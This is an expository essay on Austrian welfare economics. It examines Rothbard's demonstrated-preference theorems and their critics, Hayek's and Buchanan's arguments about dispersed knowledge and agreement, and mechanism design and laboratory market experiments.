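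Economists have a reason to prefer dollars. The richer person can fully compensate the poorer one by handing over 500 dollars, but cannot hand over spare hours of life. This reason is only as strong as the case for the compensation test.

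## Rothbard's claim that only voluntary exchange can be shown to raise welfare

Rothbard wanted to do without weights, compensation tests and social welfare functions. He agreed with Robbins that economists cannot scientifically add one person's gain to another's loss. In *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, he argued that economists can still prove, without making any ethical judgement, that the free market always raises welfare and that no act of government can ever raise it.

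### The argument step by step

The proof starts from demonstrated preference, the principle that only an actual choice reveals what a person prefers, and only at that moment. If a man goes to a concert when he could have seen a film, an economist may conclude that he preferred the concert, but not that he would choose it again tomorrow. Rothbard thought Samuelson had overlooked this. In his theory of "revealed preference", Samuelson tried to infer a person's whole ranking from many separate purchases. That works only if the ranking stays the same throughout, and Rothbard saw nothing irrational in people changing their minds.

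The rest of the argument runs as follows:

1. Two people who make a voluntary exchange each choose it over not making it, so each expects to gain.
2. Economists may say that "social utility", Rothbard's term for the welfare of society, has risen only if the change is a Pareto improvement. Rothbard called this the unanimity rule.
3. Nobody outside the exchange has shown by any action that it hurts them.
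4. Every voluntary exchange therefore raises social utility. So does the free market, which is simply the name for all such exchanges.
5. When a government forbids or compels an exchange, the officials expect to gain, or they would not do it. At least one of the people they coerce loses.
6. Everything a government does depends on taxes, which are compulsory payments. If everyone would have paid the same amount willingly, there would be no need for compulsion.
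7. No act of government can therefore increase social utility.

Critics call the two conclusions Rothbard's welfare theorems, but they differ from the standard ones. The standard first theorem is about Pareto optima in competitive markets, whereas Rothbard's is about single exchanges and requires only consent. By his theorem, social utility rises when Ann and Ben agree to swap one apple for one loaf, even though further swaps could still help them both.

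If two people stop trading, Rothbard would not say that they have missed anything, because in his view their failure to trade shows that at least one of them would not have gained at that moment. As Caplan explains in *The Austrian Search for Realistic Foundations*, Rothbard thought it confused to talk about preferences that people have but do not act on. Rothbard could therefore write that the free market "maximizes" social utility, though he warned readers not to think of this as a quantity.

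Rothbard insisted that his theorems were not ethical claims. He wrote in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* that they imply "no plea for laissez-faire", and that a reader who admired coercion could use them to argue for a more powerful state. He pointed out that most economists were willing to recommend any change that passed the unanimity rule, and he thought anyone who did so consistently would have to support an extreme form of laissez-faire. But that recommendation would come from the economist's value judgement, not from the theorems.

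### The envious neighbour and the buggy maker

The third step is the weakest. Suppose Dan hates seeing his neighbour drive a new car. The sale benefits the neighbour and the dealer but seems to make Dan worse off. Rothbard replied that economists know nothing about Dan's envy unless Dan acts on it, and that even a pamphlet Dan published against the sale might be a joke or a lie. In *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*, he called such envy "pure moonshine" from the economist's point of view.

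This establishes only that nobody has shown that Dan loses, whereas the unanimity rule requires that he does not lose. Rothbard later came close to admitting the difference. *A defense of Austrian welfare economics* (Fegley and Israel, 2024) quotes an essay in which he accepted that historians may know that envious neighbours "do lose in utility". He maintained that economists must still affirm that social utility has increased. But if economists ignore what historians know, they should report only that they have found no loser.

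Dan could also reveal his preference peacefully, though Rothbard thought that a bystander could demonstrate dislike of other people's exchanges only by an invasive act, such as violence. Suppose Dan puts a hundred dollars on the dealer's desk and offers it in return for cancelling the sale. If the dealer refuses, the sale goes ahead and leaves Dan worse off, even though he showed his preference as visibly as the buyer did.

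A buggy maker whose business collapses when customers switch to cars is a harder case, because his loss is more than a feeling. Rothbard answered that he makes the best exchanges open to him both before and after the change. He may prefer the earlier period, but he no longer lives in it, and no economist can compare his utility at two different times. He could bring back the old conditions only by forcing other people to change what they buy.

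Rothbard defended cartels in the same way. He argued that if producers agree to raise their prices, economists cannot say that buyers are worse off than they were last year, but a government that bans the cartel demonstrably hurts the producers.

This reply concerns time, but the objection does not depend on time. On the day a customer buys a car, the buggy maker is worse off than he would have been that day if the customer had bought a buggy. To claim that the sale raises social utility, Rothbard has to disregard this loss, just as he disregards Dan's envy.

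Block (2025), in *Rejoinder to Wysocki and Dominiak on Blackmail Law*, offers a different defence. He argues that typewriter makers who went bankrupt because of computers are no longer part of the market, just as someone asking a million dollars for a pencil is not part of it. But the unanimity rule covers everyone, including people who cannot find a buyer.

Rothbard's defence also weakens his first theorem. If nobody's utility can be compared over time, the theorem shows only that the people who made each exchange judged it better than not making it. It cannot show that people in a market economy are better off than they were ten years ago.

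### Can economists show that a government does harm?

Rothbard's case against government relies on information that demonstrated preference excludes. Suppose a government bans the sale of bread on Sundays. Rothbard thought it clear that the ban hurts the baker and the customer, because they would otherwise have traded. But they did not trade, so no action shows that both would have gained. A sale on Saturday does not show it either, since their preferences may have changed overnight. The ban suggests that officials expected people to buy bread, but officials can be wrong. Anyone who relies on common sense to conclude that the ban hurts somebody must also accept the common-sense view that some people envy their neighbours.

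Services that benefit everyone at once raise another problem. Baumol had argued that people might willingly accept compulsory taxes for dams, defence and the like, because each person would pay if everyone else had to. Suppose a dam would cost each of a hundred households $10 and give each $15 worth of protection. If each contribution makes the dam a little higher, a household's own $10 buys it only about 15 cents' worth of protection. Every household may therefore refuse to pay, although all would prefer a rule that made everybody pay.

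One of Rothbard's replies in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* was that people who really preferred the dam would agree to pay without being forced. This is wrong because a household in the example that keeps its ten dollars shows that it prefers the money to 15 cents' worth of protection, not that it prefers having no dam.

Rothbard also argued that free riders do no harm. If two people build a dam for themselves and a third benefits without paying, nobody loses. That is true, but Baumol was worried that the dam might not be built at all if each person waited for others to pay for it.

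Rothbard's best reply to Baumol was that if even one person would rather have no dam than a compulsory tax, the tax is not voluntary for everyone. This is a good objection to calling the state a voluntary institution, but it does not show that the tax does more harm than good.

Caplan pressed this last point in 1999, arguing that if economists cannot weigh gains against losses, the effect of government intervention on social utility is indeterminate. Rothbard's theory would then justify only "agnosticism about—not denial of—the benefits of state". Michal Kvasnička agreed in 2008 that the theory was a very weak basis for criticising government. David Prychitko had already accused Rothbard of contradicting himself by writing that economists can say nothing about social utility when the government intervenes, and then concluding that intervention can never increase it.

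In *Social welfare, interventionism, and indeterminacy*, Wysocki and Dominiak (2024) quote all three critics and reply that indeterminacy can be strong or weak. If the effect is strongly indeterminate, social utility may have risen, fallen or stayed the same. Weak indeterminacy rules out a rise. They attribute the weak version to Rothbard, and this reading removes the contradiction and makes his criticism of government much stronger.

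They start from Rothbard's rule that economists can say social utility has risen only if nobody loses, and infer that it has not risen if somebody does. But this confuses what economists can say with what is true. If a doctor may diagnose a fracture only from an X-ray, the lack of an X-ray doesn't show that the patient has no fracture.

A passage in *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market* suggests a better way to remove the contradiction. Rothbard explained there that to increase social utility is to "increase the utility of all affected individuals". By this definition, a tax that hurts anyone cannot increase social utility. But if decreasing social utility means making everyone affected worse off, the tax cannot decrease it either, as long as one official gains. Rothbard accepted in a later essay that economists cannot say that any state action decreases social utility.

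The second theorem is then consistent but has little content. A vaccination programme that saves thousands of lives fails the test if one unwilling taxpayer contributes a dollar. Wysocki and Dominiak think that an institution which can never raise social utility has no welfare-related point. But in this sense the theorem means only that somebody loses from everything a government does. Most supporters of government already accept that, so Caplan's charge still holds.

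### Blackmail and the unwanted fridge

The philosophers Wysocki and Dominiak attacked both of Rothbard's theorems a year before they defended him against Caplan. In *How Does Justice Relate to Economic Welfare?* (2023), they argue that whether an exchange is just and whether it raises welfare are separate questions.

They distinguish two ways of gaining. A person gains relatively if they prefer what they chose to the alternative on offer. They gain absolutely if they are also better off than if the other person had never dealt with them. A highwayman's victim who hands over her money gains relatively, because she would rather lose the money than her life, but she would have been better off never meeting him. Someone who buys a car gains in both ways.

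Suppose a blackmailer demands a million dollars to keep a secret. Rothbard and many of his followers think blackmail should be legal, because gossip violates nobody's rights. A target who pays is better off than if he had refused, but worse off than if there had been no blackmailer, when he would have kept both his money and his reputation.

In their last case, a man has a broken fridge in his yard that would be expensive to remove. He is delighted to see a thief taking it and does nothing to stop him. The theft violates the owner's property rights, but the owner gains in both ways.

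| Case | Violates rights, in Rothbard's view? | Better than the alternative on offer? | Better than no contact at all? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car dealer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Blackmailer | No | Yes | No |
| Highwayman | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fridge thief | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These cases create a dilemma for Rothbard. If a relative gain is enough to count as a benefit, the highwayman's victim benefits too, and robbery can raise social utility. If the gain must be absolute, blackmail lowers the target's welfare although it is just, and the theft of the fridge raises its owner's welfare although it is unjust.

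Fegley and Israel answer that economists can know nothing about absolute gains. They quote an example from Jeffrey Herbener, another defender of Rothbard. A man at dinner with friends stays at the table when the conversation turns to a subject he dislikes. An observer can tell at each moment that he prefers staying to leaving, but not whether the evening has left him better off than he was before it. Fegley and Israel add that blackmail also affects people who would enjoy reading the secret, and that the target in effect competes with them for it.

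This reply rules out the last column of the table, so something else must distinguish blackmail from robbery. Fegley and Israel point to the alternative each victim faces. The blackmailer threatens to publish a secret, which he has a right to do, whereas the highwayman threatens to kill his victim, so she pays for a life that already belongs to her.

Block draws the line in the same place and compares blackmail with other exchanges. If your neighbour's tree blocks your view, you may pay him to trim it, although you would be better off if neither he nor the tree existed. A man may pay for his girlfriend's younger brother to go to the cinema, although he would rather the boy were not at home. Block thinks these exchanges obviously benefit both sides, and that blackmail is no different.

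These are good examples of exchanges that are worthwhile even though the payer would rather the other person weren't there. Another of his examples fails because it misapplies Wysocki and Dominiak's standard, which compares a purchase with never dealing with the seller. He says that by this standard, a shopper who pays 50 dollars for shoes she values at 60 does not gain absolutely, because getting them free would have been better still. But if she had never dealt with the shopkeeper, she would not have the shoes.

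Block also concedes that handing money to a robber is a Pareto improvement compared with being shot, and that "it all depends upon the starting point". Rothbard's theory therefore needs a reason for choosing one starting point over another, and his defenders' reason is that people have rights.

Both replies to the fridge example begin with what an observer can know. The owner may have kept still because he was afraid of the thief or too lazy to get up. If he wanted to be rid of the fridge, he could have put a "free" sign on it. This is a fair use of demonstrated preference, but it limits only what economists can prove and leaves open whether a theft can benefit its victim.

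Fegley and Israel also deny that the thief violated anyone's rights, because the owner welcomed what he did. They compare him to a man who leans in to kiss a woman without knowing whether she wants him to. If she kisses him back, he has not wronged her. This protects the second theorem only by defining rights violations to exclude any act that the victim welcomes.

The argument can also be used to defend taxation, because if silent approval can turn a theft into a gift, a citizen who silently approves of a tax has lost nothing either. Fegley and Israel accept that a country of entirely willing taxpayers would be admirable, but they want people to consent explicitly, which the fridge's owner never did.

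According to Czyżniewski's *Are there really any errors in the Austrian theory of welfare?* (2024), Dawid Megger compared paying 10,000 dollars to a blackmailer with paying it to a tax collector in a 2021 book, and argued that the two affect the payer's welfare similarly. Czyżniewski objects that only the tax collector can use force, but he agrees that Rothbard's theory has significant gaps. Dominiak has since tried to narrow the problem by arguing that some blackmail is fraud, which libertarians already want to ban, according to the editors' introduction to a special issue of *Philosophical Problems in Science* (2024).

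### Who owns what

Suppose Ann stands at a gate across a lane and asks Ben for a dollar to let him through. Ben pays because the other way round takes an hour. If Ann owns the lane, then for Rothbard this is a voluntary exchange and raises social utility. If Ben owns it, Ann is robbing him, and economists cannot say that social utility has risen. Yet Ann and Ben do the same things in both cases, and their preferences could be the same too. An economist watching them would have to find out who owns the lane before applying Rothbard's theorems.

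His other hard cases depend on the same question. He excluded smoke and noise from the free market because they invade other people's property. Another case was Stigler's burglars, who lose when the police stop them. Rothbard conceded in *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market* that the police do not maximise everyone's utility, but wrote that they maximise the utility of "noncriminals". He therefore had to decide who was a criminal before he decided whose losses mattered.

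An economist could look up who owns the lane in the land register without making an ethical judgement. But tax laws are also laws, and if they entitle the government to a fifth of every wage, a tax collector resembles a landlord collecting rent, and the argument against taxes fails. Rothbard could not accept this. In his 1956 essay he applied the same analysis to governments and criminals, while acknowledging that only governments act legally.

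He therefore needed an account of rightful ownership that does not depend on the law. His followers usually say that people own themselves, whatever they were the first to use, and whatever others have given or sold to them. A historian could in principle find out who first farmed a field without approving of this rule, so an economist could use the rule to define "voluntary" and remain neutral.

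But the result would be equally neutral under a different rule of ownership. Someone who thinks that everyone owns an equal share of the earth could define "voluntary" accordingly and prove, by the same steps, that a landlord who charges for more than his share is intervening in the market. Choosing between the two theorems requires deciding who ought to own the land.

Rothbard's treatment of inequality depends on the same choice. He argued that the free market has no separate "distribution" of income to judge, because people have money only if they or their ancestors sold something that others wanted. This argument does not account for people whose ancestors lost their land to an invading army.

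Rothbard's defenders largely accept that his claim about welfare depends on a prior theory of property. Herbener defines a voluntary exchange as one in which neither side uses or threatens violence against the other's "naturally-owned property". Fegley and Israel call the theory of justice the "logical prerequisite" of welfare economics and say that in 1956 Rothbard took the ethics behind free exchange for granted. He later worked out that ethics in *The Ethics of Liberty*, where, according to *M. N. Rothbard*, he used private property to connect value-free economics with libertarian philosophy.

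Fegley and Israel do not think this damages the theory, because economists can still reason neutrally once a theory of justice has settled who owns what. They are right that such reasoning is possible, since two people who trade without violating a given set of property rights each expect to do better than by not trading. But Rothbard claimed to have shown, "without engaging in any ethical judgment whatever", that no act of government can raise social utility. That conclusion follows only if taxpayers are entitled to the money the government takes.

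Rothbard thought there were two separate arguments for the free market, one moral and one economic. Wysocki and Dominiak also argue that if exchanges raise welfare only because they respect rights, the economic argument depends on the moral one. Fegley and Israel answer that the economic argument was always about the greater material wealth that free markets produce, not about welfare in this sense. That may be a good argument, but it requires evidence about production, which the two theorems do not supply.

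Ludwig von Mises, the Austrian economist on whose work Rothbard built, proposed a more modest way to keep economics free of value judgements. According to *Austrian Welfare Economics?*, he thought economists should evaluate arguments about what policies do, rather than the policies themselves. If a government caps the price of milk so that poor families can buy more of it, an economist can point out that farmers will produce less. This requires no theory of who rightfully owns the milk, but like Hennipman's conditional advice, it does not settle whether the government should drop the cap.

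## Hayek and Buchanan on why no observer can know the optimum in advance

An optimum for Ann and Ben is easy to find because the example states how each of them scores a bundle of apples and loaves. Nobody has such scores for everyone in a country. Hayek and Buchanan argued that no observer could work out a country's optimum before people trade.

Hayek and Buchanan had different reasons for thinking that no observer can know the optimum in advance, and the two are easy to confuse. Baird (1989), in *James Buchanan and the Austrians*, for example, stresses how much Buchanan shares with Hayek and Kirzner. On Hayek's argument, Ann and Ben each know their own scoring rule, but nobody knows both. Someone who did could calculate that 5 of each is an optimum. On Buchanan's argument, Ann and Ben settle on their scoring rules only as they trade, so before they start, even someone who knew everything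 else about them could not calculate an optimum.

### Facts that nobody holds in one place

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) accepted Hicks's test of equal rates. If one person knew everybody's preferences and all the available resources, the problem of finding the best use of those resources would be "purely one of logic". But he argued that no society faces this problem, because nobody ever has all that information.

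Hayek was thinking of everyday facts, such as an idle machine or a ship about to sail half empty, rather than scientific knowledge, which a panel of experts could perhaps collect. People on the spot can use such facts at once, while a statistician would have to lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter for the decision.

Prices let people respond to facts they have never heard of. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarcer because a source of supply has gone or somebody has found a new use for it. Almost none of the people who respond know which of these happened, and users of tin don't need to. They see the price rise and use less, some switch to substitutes, and the makers of those substitutes adjust in turn.

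Hayek still thought a solution existed. He wrote that it was "just conceptually possible" for a single mind with all the information to reach the same result as the price system. He was arguing against the belief that a planning board could do this in practice.

Kirzner, in *The Economic Calculation Debate*, argues that prices both pass on information that somebody already has and alert people to opportunities that nobody has yet noticed. The tin example is mainly about passing on information, since somebody already knows why tin is scarce. Hayek turned to unnoticed opportunities in a 1968 lecture, translated as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002). He pointed out that holding a sporting contest would be absurd if we already knew who would win. Textbook theory starts from a given list of scarce goods, but people find out which things are scarce, or are goods at all, by competing.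 A baker who starts opening on Sundays learns whether anybody wants bread then.

Hayek therefore argued that nobody can measure how well competition works in the cases that matter. To know what share of the useful facts people have discovered, an observer would need a complete list of those facts, and anyone with that list would not need competition to discover them. Hayek thought economists could only compare societies that rely on competition with societies that do not, and that the historical evidence strongly favoured competition.

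This is a good argument against anyone who claims to know how far a real economy is from its optimum, including people who claim that a free market is close to it. Hayek said in the same lecture that the market gets us somewhere near the limit of what an economy could produce, but by his own argument he could not have checked this.

The argument is weaker against more limited claims, because an observer who cannot identify the optimum may still identify an improvement. If a law forbids households to swap their rations and two neighbours want to trade tea for coffee, an official can see that letting them trade would be a Pareto improvement without knowing anything about the rest of the economy. Hayek thought that when we find such an opportunity, a government or a powerful private group has usually been blocking it.

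Hayek also redefined the optimum. He thought a market's results could not be added up into a total, because a market serves no single list of aims. He preferred to speak of "order", the degree to which people's expectations of one another come true, and Kirzner and Roy Cordato later built their own standards on related ideas. In his view, the best we can do is choose rules that improve the prospects of a person picked at random. This is an attractive aim, but choosing it over, say, improving the prospects of the poorest person is a value judgement.

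### Preferences that form in the course of trading

In 1982 the political theorist Norman Barry wrote that the order in a market looks like the work of "some omniscient designing mind". Many defenders of markets had made similar remarks, and Buchanan thought they were giving the game away. Buchanan's *Order Defined in the Process of its Emergence* (1982) is only a few paragraphs long, and its argument runs roughly as follows:

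1. The order in a market is by definition the outcome of voluntary exchange, so it cannot exist apart from the trading.
2. Economists who think an all-knowing designer could copy this outcome assume that people bring complete rankings to the market with them.
3. If people did, they would never really choose. They would only carry out calculations whose answers were already fixed.
4. People do really choose. An economist can afterwards write down a ranking that fits what they did, but they formed that ranking by choosing.
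5. People therefore don't know what they will choose until they enter the market.
6. So it is "logically impossible" for an omniscient designer to know either, unless people have no free will.

He concluded that economists should judge a market by its process rather than by comparing its result with an ideal.

The last step does not follow from the one before it. Other people often know what we will choose before we know it ourselves. A waiter who has served Dan every Friday for ten years may know, while Dan is still reading the menu, that he will order the fish. A designer who knew far more than the waiter might be able to predict all of Dan's choices, even if Dan felt uncertain about them.

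Buchanan's proviso about free will is meant to fill this gap. If nothing true today settles what Dan will choose tomorrow, nobody can deduce his choice from today's facts. But this relies on a disputed view of freedom. Many philosophers think that Dan chooses freely if he acts on his own reasons, even if someone who understood those reasons could have predicted his choice. If they are right, people can have free will and the designer can still know what they will choose. Calling the designer's task logically impossible is therefore too strong.

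Preferences that change through trading are also not enough for Buchanan's argument, which requires people's choices to be undetermined. Suppose Ann dislikes olives until she has tried them three times, and after that prefers them to apples. She forms this preference by trading, but a designer who knew how her tastes develop could still predict what she will end up with. The common experience of discovering what we like therefore doesn't show that our choices are undetermined.

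A more modest version of this claim is plausible. People often have no settled view of what they would pay for something unfamiliar, so any list of preferences drawn up beforehand would have gaps. The gaps may be large for a new invention and small for bread, which most customers buy out of habit.

Under Buchanan's definition, the efficient outcome is whatever voluntary exchange produces, so calling a free market efficient is no praise. Buchanan (1988), in *Market Failure and Political Failure*, asked how economists can judge the market by its efficiency if people attain efficiency only through the market. That is a fair question, but it rules out a favourable verdict as much as an unfavourable one. Buchanan did think that markets can fall short. Brennan (2015), one of his co-authors, reports that Buchanan fully accepted the usual argument about public goods, such as Baumol's dams. He therefore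 needed another way to identify an improvement, and he had proposed one more than twenty years before the 1988 paper.

### Agreement as the test of a proposal

Buchanan (1959), in *Positive Economics, Welfare Economics, and Political Economy*, objected that welfare economists write as if they could read other people's preferences. He thought that an economist can only guess at them, and should treat each proposed reform as a hypothesis that it could make everybody better off. The proposal must include compensation for anyone it would otherwise hurt. Buchanan considered the hypothesis confirmed if everyone affected agreed to the proposal, and refuted if they did not.

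In the essay, which appears in Czech in *Politika očima ekonoma* (2017), Buchanan compared the economist to a doctor who prescribes one treatment and tries another if the patient stays ill. A doctor can see whether the patient has recovered, but Buchanan thought that only agreement, not a rise in national income, could show that a reform had worked.

Buchanan's main example was a factory whose smoke bothers its neighbours. Suppose the smoke costs each of a hundred households $30 a year, and a filter that would stop it costs the factory $2,000 a year. An economist could propose a tax of $25 on each household and a payment of $2,500 to the factory. Each household would gain $5 and the factory $500, so everyone has a reason to agree. Buchanan argued that if the harm is real, at least one such scheme must be acceptable to everybody.

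This improves on Kaldor's test because the losers themselves decide whether the compensation is enough. It also differs from Rothbard's version of the unanimity rule, which he thought no act of government could pass. Buchanan believed, as Brennan explains, that people can make exchanges through politics and that economists should look for those exchanges.

However, agreement is much better evidence for a proposal than disagreement is against it. The factory's owner might reject $2,500 hoping for $2,900, and a household that hates the smoke might claim not to mind it to avoid the tax. The proposal would then fail even though it would have made everyone better off. Buchanan replied to the problem of the stubborn owner in a footnote, where he said that an owner who refuses a fair offer may never get another, and that the neighbours can veto any scheme that gives the owner too much of the gain.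 Both points give the owner a reason to bargain sensibly, but the neighbours' veto could also block a good proposal.

Three years later, Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, took account of the time and effort that bargaining requires. They imagined people choosing a constitution before they know which side they will be on in later disputes. These people might all agree to let a majority decide many questions, because waiting for everyone's consent would be worse for them than occasionally losing a vote. Buchanan and Tullock admitted that this leaves the economist without a test. When a bill needs only 51 percent of the votes, its supporters have no reason to compensate the other 49 percent, so nobody finds out whether everyone would have accepted some other version.

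### The power of those who already have something

Critics complained that Buchanan's test protects whatever distribution of wealth and power exists, because a change needs everybody's consent and leaving things as they are does not. If Ann already has 9.9 apples and 9.9 loaves, no reallocation can win both her agreement and Ben's, so the division stays as it is. If each had started with 5 apples and 5 loaves, that division would have been equally secure.

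Boettke (2013), in *Peter Boettke's second comment on Brennan et al*, considers a company whose legal monopoly on importing sugar brings it a million dollars a year. He accepts that reformers would have to offer the company the present value of all the income it expects to lose, and convince it that they will pay. But he denies that this favours the company morally. On his reading, Buchanan gave the existing state of affairs "absolutely no normative weight" and started from it only because any actual reform has to.

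Buchanan gave a similar answer in 1959. He said that the purpose of compensation is to find out which changes are improvements, and that it need not freeze the distribution. Rich people might vote for a tax that helps the poor, for example, if they knew that other rich people would have to pay it too. He also required compensation only for deliberate changes in the rules, so a candle maker who loses customers to electric light has no claim to it, and neither does a thief arrested under an existing law.

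These replies work if the test only limits what economists may claim. When the sugar company refuses to give up its monopoly, an economist who follows Buchanan should say that nobody has shown the reform to be a Pareto improvement. Citizens can still abolish the monopoly for other reasons. But Buchanan sometimes went further. He called compensation desirable, and wrote that this merely restated "the classical liberal conception of democracy itself" (quoted in Students For Liberty, 2024). If the test also guides what a society should do, everyone who benefits from an unjust law can veto changes to it.

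Slavery shows how serious this is. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies in the 1830s, the government paid the owners £20 million and the enslaved people nothing. Buchanan's test would have required the owners' consent to abolition but not the enslaved people's consent to slavery, because slavery was already the law. Even if the payment was a practical necessity, it is hard to argue that abolition would have been less of an improvement without it.

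### Comparing real markets with an ideal

The Chicago economist Harold Demsetz made a related complaint in 1969. Arrow had argued that private firms would spend too little on research, partly because they cannot insure themselves against failure or charge everyone who benefits from what they learn. Demsetz objected that Arrow was taking a "nirvana approach" by comparing a real market with an ideal that no institution could achieve. He thought economists should compare institutions that could exist. For example, insurance against failed research would give researchers less reason to try hard. If this harm outweighed the benefits of the insurance, the lack of insurance would not be a defect of the market.

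Hayek had said much the same in his lecture the year before, when he called it unfair to judge the market "from the top down", by a standard that no known method can reach. Buchanan later illustrated the point with a vote on a tax. Suppose a product harms some people, and that a tax of the right size would produce the efficient output. The voters consist of three equal groups:

- Buyers of the product, who want no tax.
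- People whom the product harms, who want a tax high enough to stop production.
- Everybody else, who want whatever tax raises the most money, because they will share the revenue.

The tax that raises the most money wins the vote. If it is higher than the efficient tax, the third group and the people who suffer the harm vote for it, and if it is lower, the third group and the buyers do. The efficient tax wins only if it also happens to raise the most money. So an economist who shows that the market produces too much has not shown that a vote would do better.

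Demsetz's advice is sensible, but somebody still has to decide which alternatives are possible. In 1800 a comparison of feasible ways to deliver letters would have left out the prepaid stamp. If Hayek is right that people discover new methods only by trying them, nobody can be sure that the existing arrangement is the best available. The ideal can at least suggest where to look for something better.

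The ideal can mislead even as a guide. In their theory of the second best, Lipsey and Lancaster proved in 1956 that if an economy cannot meet one condition for an optimum, the best attainable state usually violates some of the others as well.

In the example of the polluting monopolist, suppose nine people each want one load of bricks and would pay 11, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3 dollars. Each load costs the brickworks $2 to make and does $5 of damage through smoke, so its full cost is $7.

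| | Price | Loads sold | Buyers' total value | Full cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | $7 | 5 | $45 | $35 | $10 |
| Competition | $2 | 9 | $63 | $63 | $0 |

A monopolist would charge $7 to make the largest profit. That price happens to equal the full cost, so only the five buyers who value a load at $7 or more get one. If the government breaks up the monopoly, competition brings the price down to the brickworks' own cost, which is one of the usual conditions for an optimum. But this adds four loads that do more harm than good, and their net harm cancels the entire gain from the first five. A tax of $5 on each load would solve the problem, but the government may be unable to impose one.

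The theorem does not imply that partial reforms usually fail. An economist who knew the size of the smoke damage could work out which reform would help, as in the table. But this requires more knowledge than checking conditions one at a time, and Hayek had given reasons to think economists often lack that knowledge.

### Efficiency when people can keep secrets

Mainstream economists took up Hayek's point about scattered knowledge. From about 1960 Leonid Hurwicz developed a mathematical theory of it, now called mechanism design, which studies how well different rules work when people have private information and may lie about it. In 1972 he proved that even for two people trading two goods, no set of rules can guarantee a Pareto optimum while also ensuring that neither person ends up worse off than without trade and that honesty is always each person's best policy.

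People can miss worthwhile trades when they keep their valuations secret. For example, a woman owns a painting that is worth either $0 or $8 to her, and a collector values it at either $2 or $10. Each person knows only their own value. Trade would be worthwhile unless the painting is worth $8 to her and $2 to him. The four possible cases are equally likely, and the gains from trade are $10, $2, $2 and $0, an average of $3.50.

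If a rule made every worthwhile trade happen, a collector who values the painting at $10 could pretend to value it at $2. He would get it half the time and pay no more than $2 on average when he did, so he would gain at least $4 on average. To have no reason to lie, he must gain at least that much by telling the truth. The same is true of an owner who values the painting at $0, since she could pretend to value it at $8. The collector has the high value half the time and the owner has the low value half the time, so their combined gains must average at least $4. Trade creates only $3.50 on average, so no rule can make every worthwhile trade happen unless somebody subsidises them.

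If the rule lets each of the two smaller trades happen only five times out of six, lying becomes less attractive and the sums balance at an average of about $3.33, the highest any rule can achieve. An observer who saw a worthwhile trade fail might call the result inefficient, but could not have prevented the failure without knowing the two people's secrets.

Bengt Holmström and Roger Myerson built this limit into the definition of efficiency in 1983. They asked economists to judge rules rather than single outcomes, and to consider only rules that give people a reason to be honest. Such a rule is efficient if no other rule of this kind would make somebody better off and nobody worse off, whatever private information each person has. An outsider without that information then cannot propose a different rule that everyone is certain to accept.

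This largely answers Demsetz, because the theory compares real arrangements with the best that is possible when people keep secrets. It answers Hayek only partly, because the economist in the example still has to know that the painting is worth 0 or 8 to its owner and how likely each value is. Hayek was also interested in facts that nobody had thought to list.

Some rules need even less information. In 1961 William Vickrey studied sealed-bid auctions in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A bidder who bids less than the item is worth to them may lose it at a price they would have been glad to pay, and one who bids more may have to pay more than it is worth to them. Everyone therefore does best by bidding what the item is worth to them, and the person who would pay the most gets it. This holds even if the auctioneer knows none of the values, so an economist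 can sometimes prove that a procedure will reach the optimum without knowing in advance what the optimum is.

None of this answers Buchanan's objection, because the theory assumes that the owner and the collector already know what the painting is worth to them, and he denied that people know this before they choose.

### Markets in the laboratory

Hayek conceded that researchers could test competition in an artificial market where they knew all the facts, but he thought the result would be "of little interest". Vernon Smith was already running such markets. In *Discovery processes, science, and 'knowledge–how'*, Smith (2015) nevertheless emphasises that Hayek's insights about competition are important to the theory and results of these experiments.

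The experimenter tells each buyer what a unit of an imaginary good is worth to them and tells each seller what it costs. In most modern versions, a buyer who has a value of 10 dollars and pays 7 keeps the other 3 in cash. Participants know only their own numbers, but the experimenter knows everyone's and can calculate the largest possible surplus before trading begins. The market's efficiency is the share of that surplus that the participants earn.

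Suppose three buyers value the good at 10, 8 and 5, and three sellers have costs of 3, 6 and 9. The surplus is largest when the buyers with 10 and 8 buy from the sellers with 3 and 6, which yields 18 minus 9, or 9. But the buyer with 5 might meet the seller with 3, and the buyer with 10 might buy from the seller with 6. Those trades yield 2 and 4, and the remaining buyer and seller cannot trade at a profit. The surplus is 6, so the market is 67 percent efficient. More trade does not always increase the surplus. If the buyers with 10, 8 and 5 buy from the sellers with 9, 6 and 3 respectively, all six people trade, but the surplus is only 5.

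The calculation adds up different people's dollars, but a score below 100 percent also means a Pareto improvement is possible if people can resell. When the market is 67 percent efficient, the buyer who values the good at 5 could sell it to the one who values it at 8, and both would gain.

Smith published his first results in 1962. In one of his markets, 11 students acted as buyers and 11 as sellers, with limits ranging from 75 cents to $3.25. Anyone could call out an offer, and anyone on the other side could accept it. The students traded for several minutes, then started again with the same numbers. Theory predicted a price of $2.00, which none of the students knew enough to calculate. The average price was $1.80 in the first round and $2.03 in the fifth. The typical gap between individual prices and the prediction fell from about 12 percent of the predicted price to 3.5 percent.

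This supports Hayek's 1945 claim that people who each know a little can together reach a result that none of them could work out. He was wrong to expect little of interest from such tests, because they let economists compare trading rules under the same conditions, which nobody can do with whole societies. But they don't test his 1968 claim about discovery, because the experimenter has already decided what the good is and what it costs to make.

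Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder showed in 1993 that traders in such markets hardly need to think. They replaced people with computer programs that made random offers and learned nothing. In five markets, each with six buyers and six sellers, programs that could not trade at a loss earned 97 to almost 100 percent of the possible surplus. Business students trading in the same markets earned 90 to 100 percent. When the programs could trade at a loss, they earned 49 to 90 percent.

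The ban on losses explains much of this. In the market with three buyers and three sellers, a random program with a value of 5 can buy only from the seller with a cost of 3, and one with a value of 8 cannot buy from the seller with a cost of 9. Programs with high values also tend to make higher offers, so they usually trade early. Simple trading rules can thus produce high efficiency without any learning, so high efficiency in a laboratory is weak evidence that people have discovered anything.

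Buchanan could accept all of these results. The experimenter assigns every value before trading begins, so the traders in these markets have the fixed preferences that he thought real people lack. To test his view, an experimenter would have to let people trade things they had not yet made up their minds about, and would then have no maximum surplus to compare the result with.

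## Austrian standards of efficiency based on discovery and coordination

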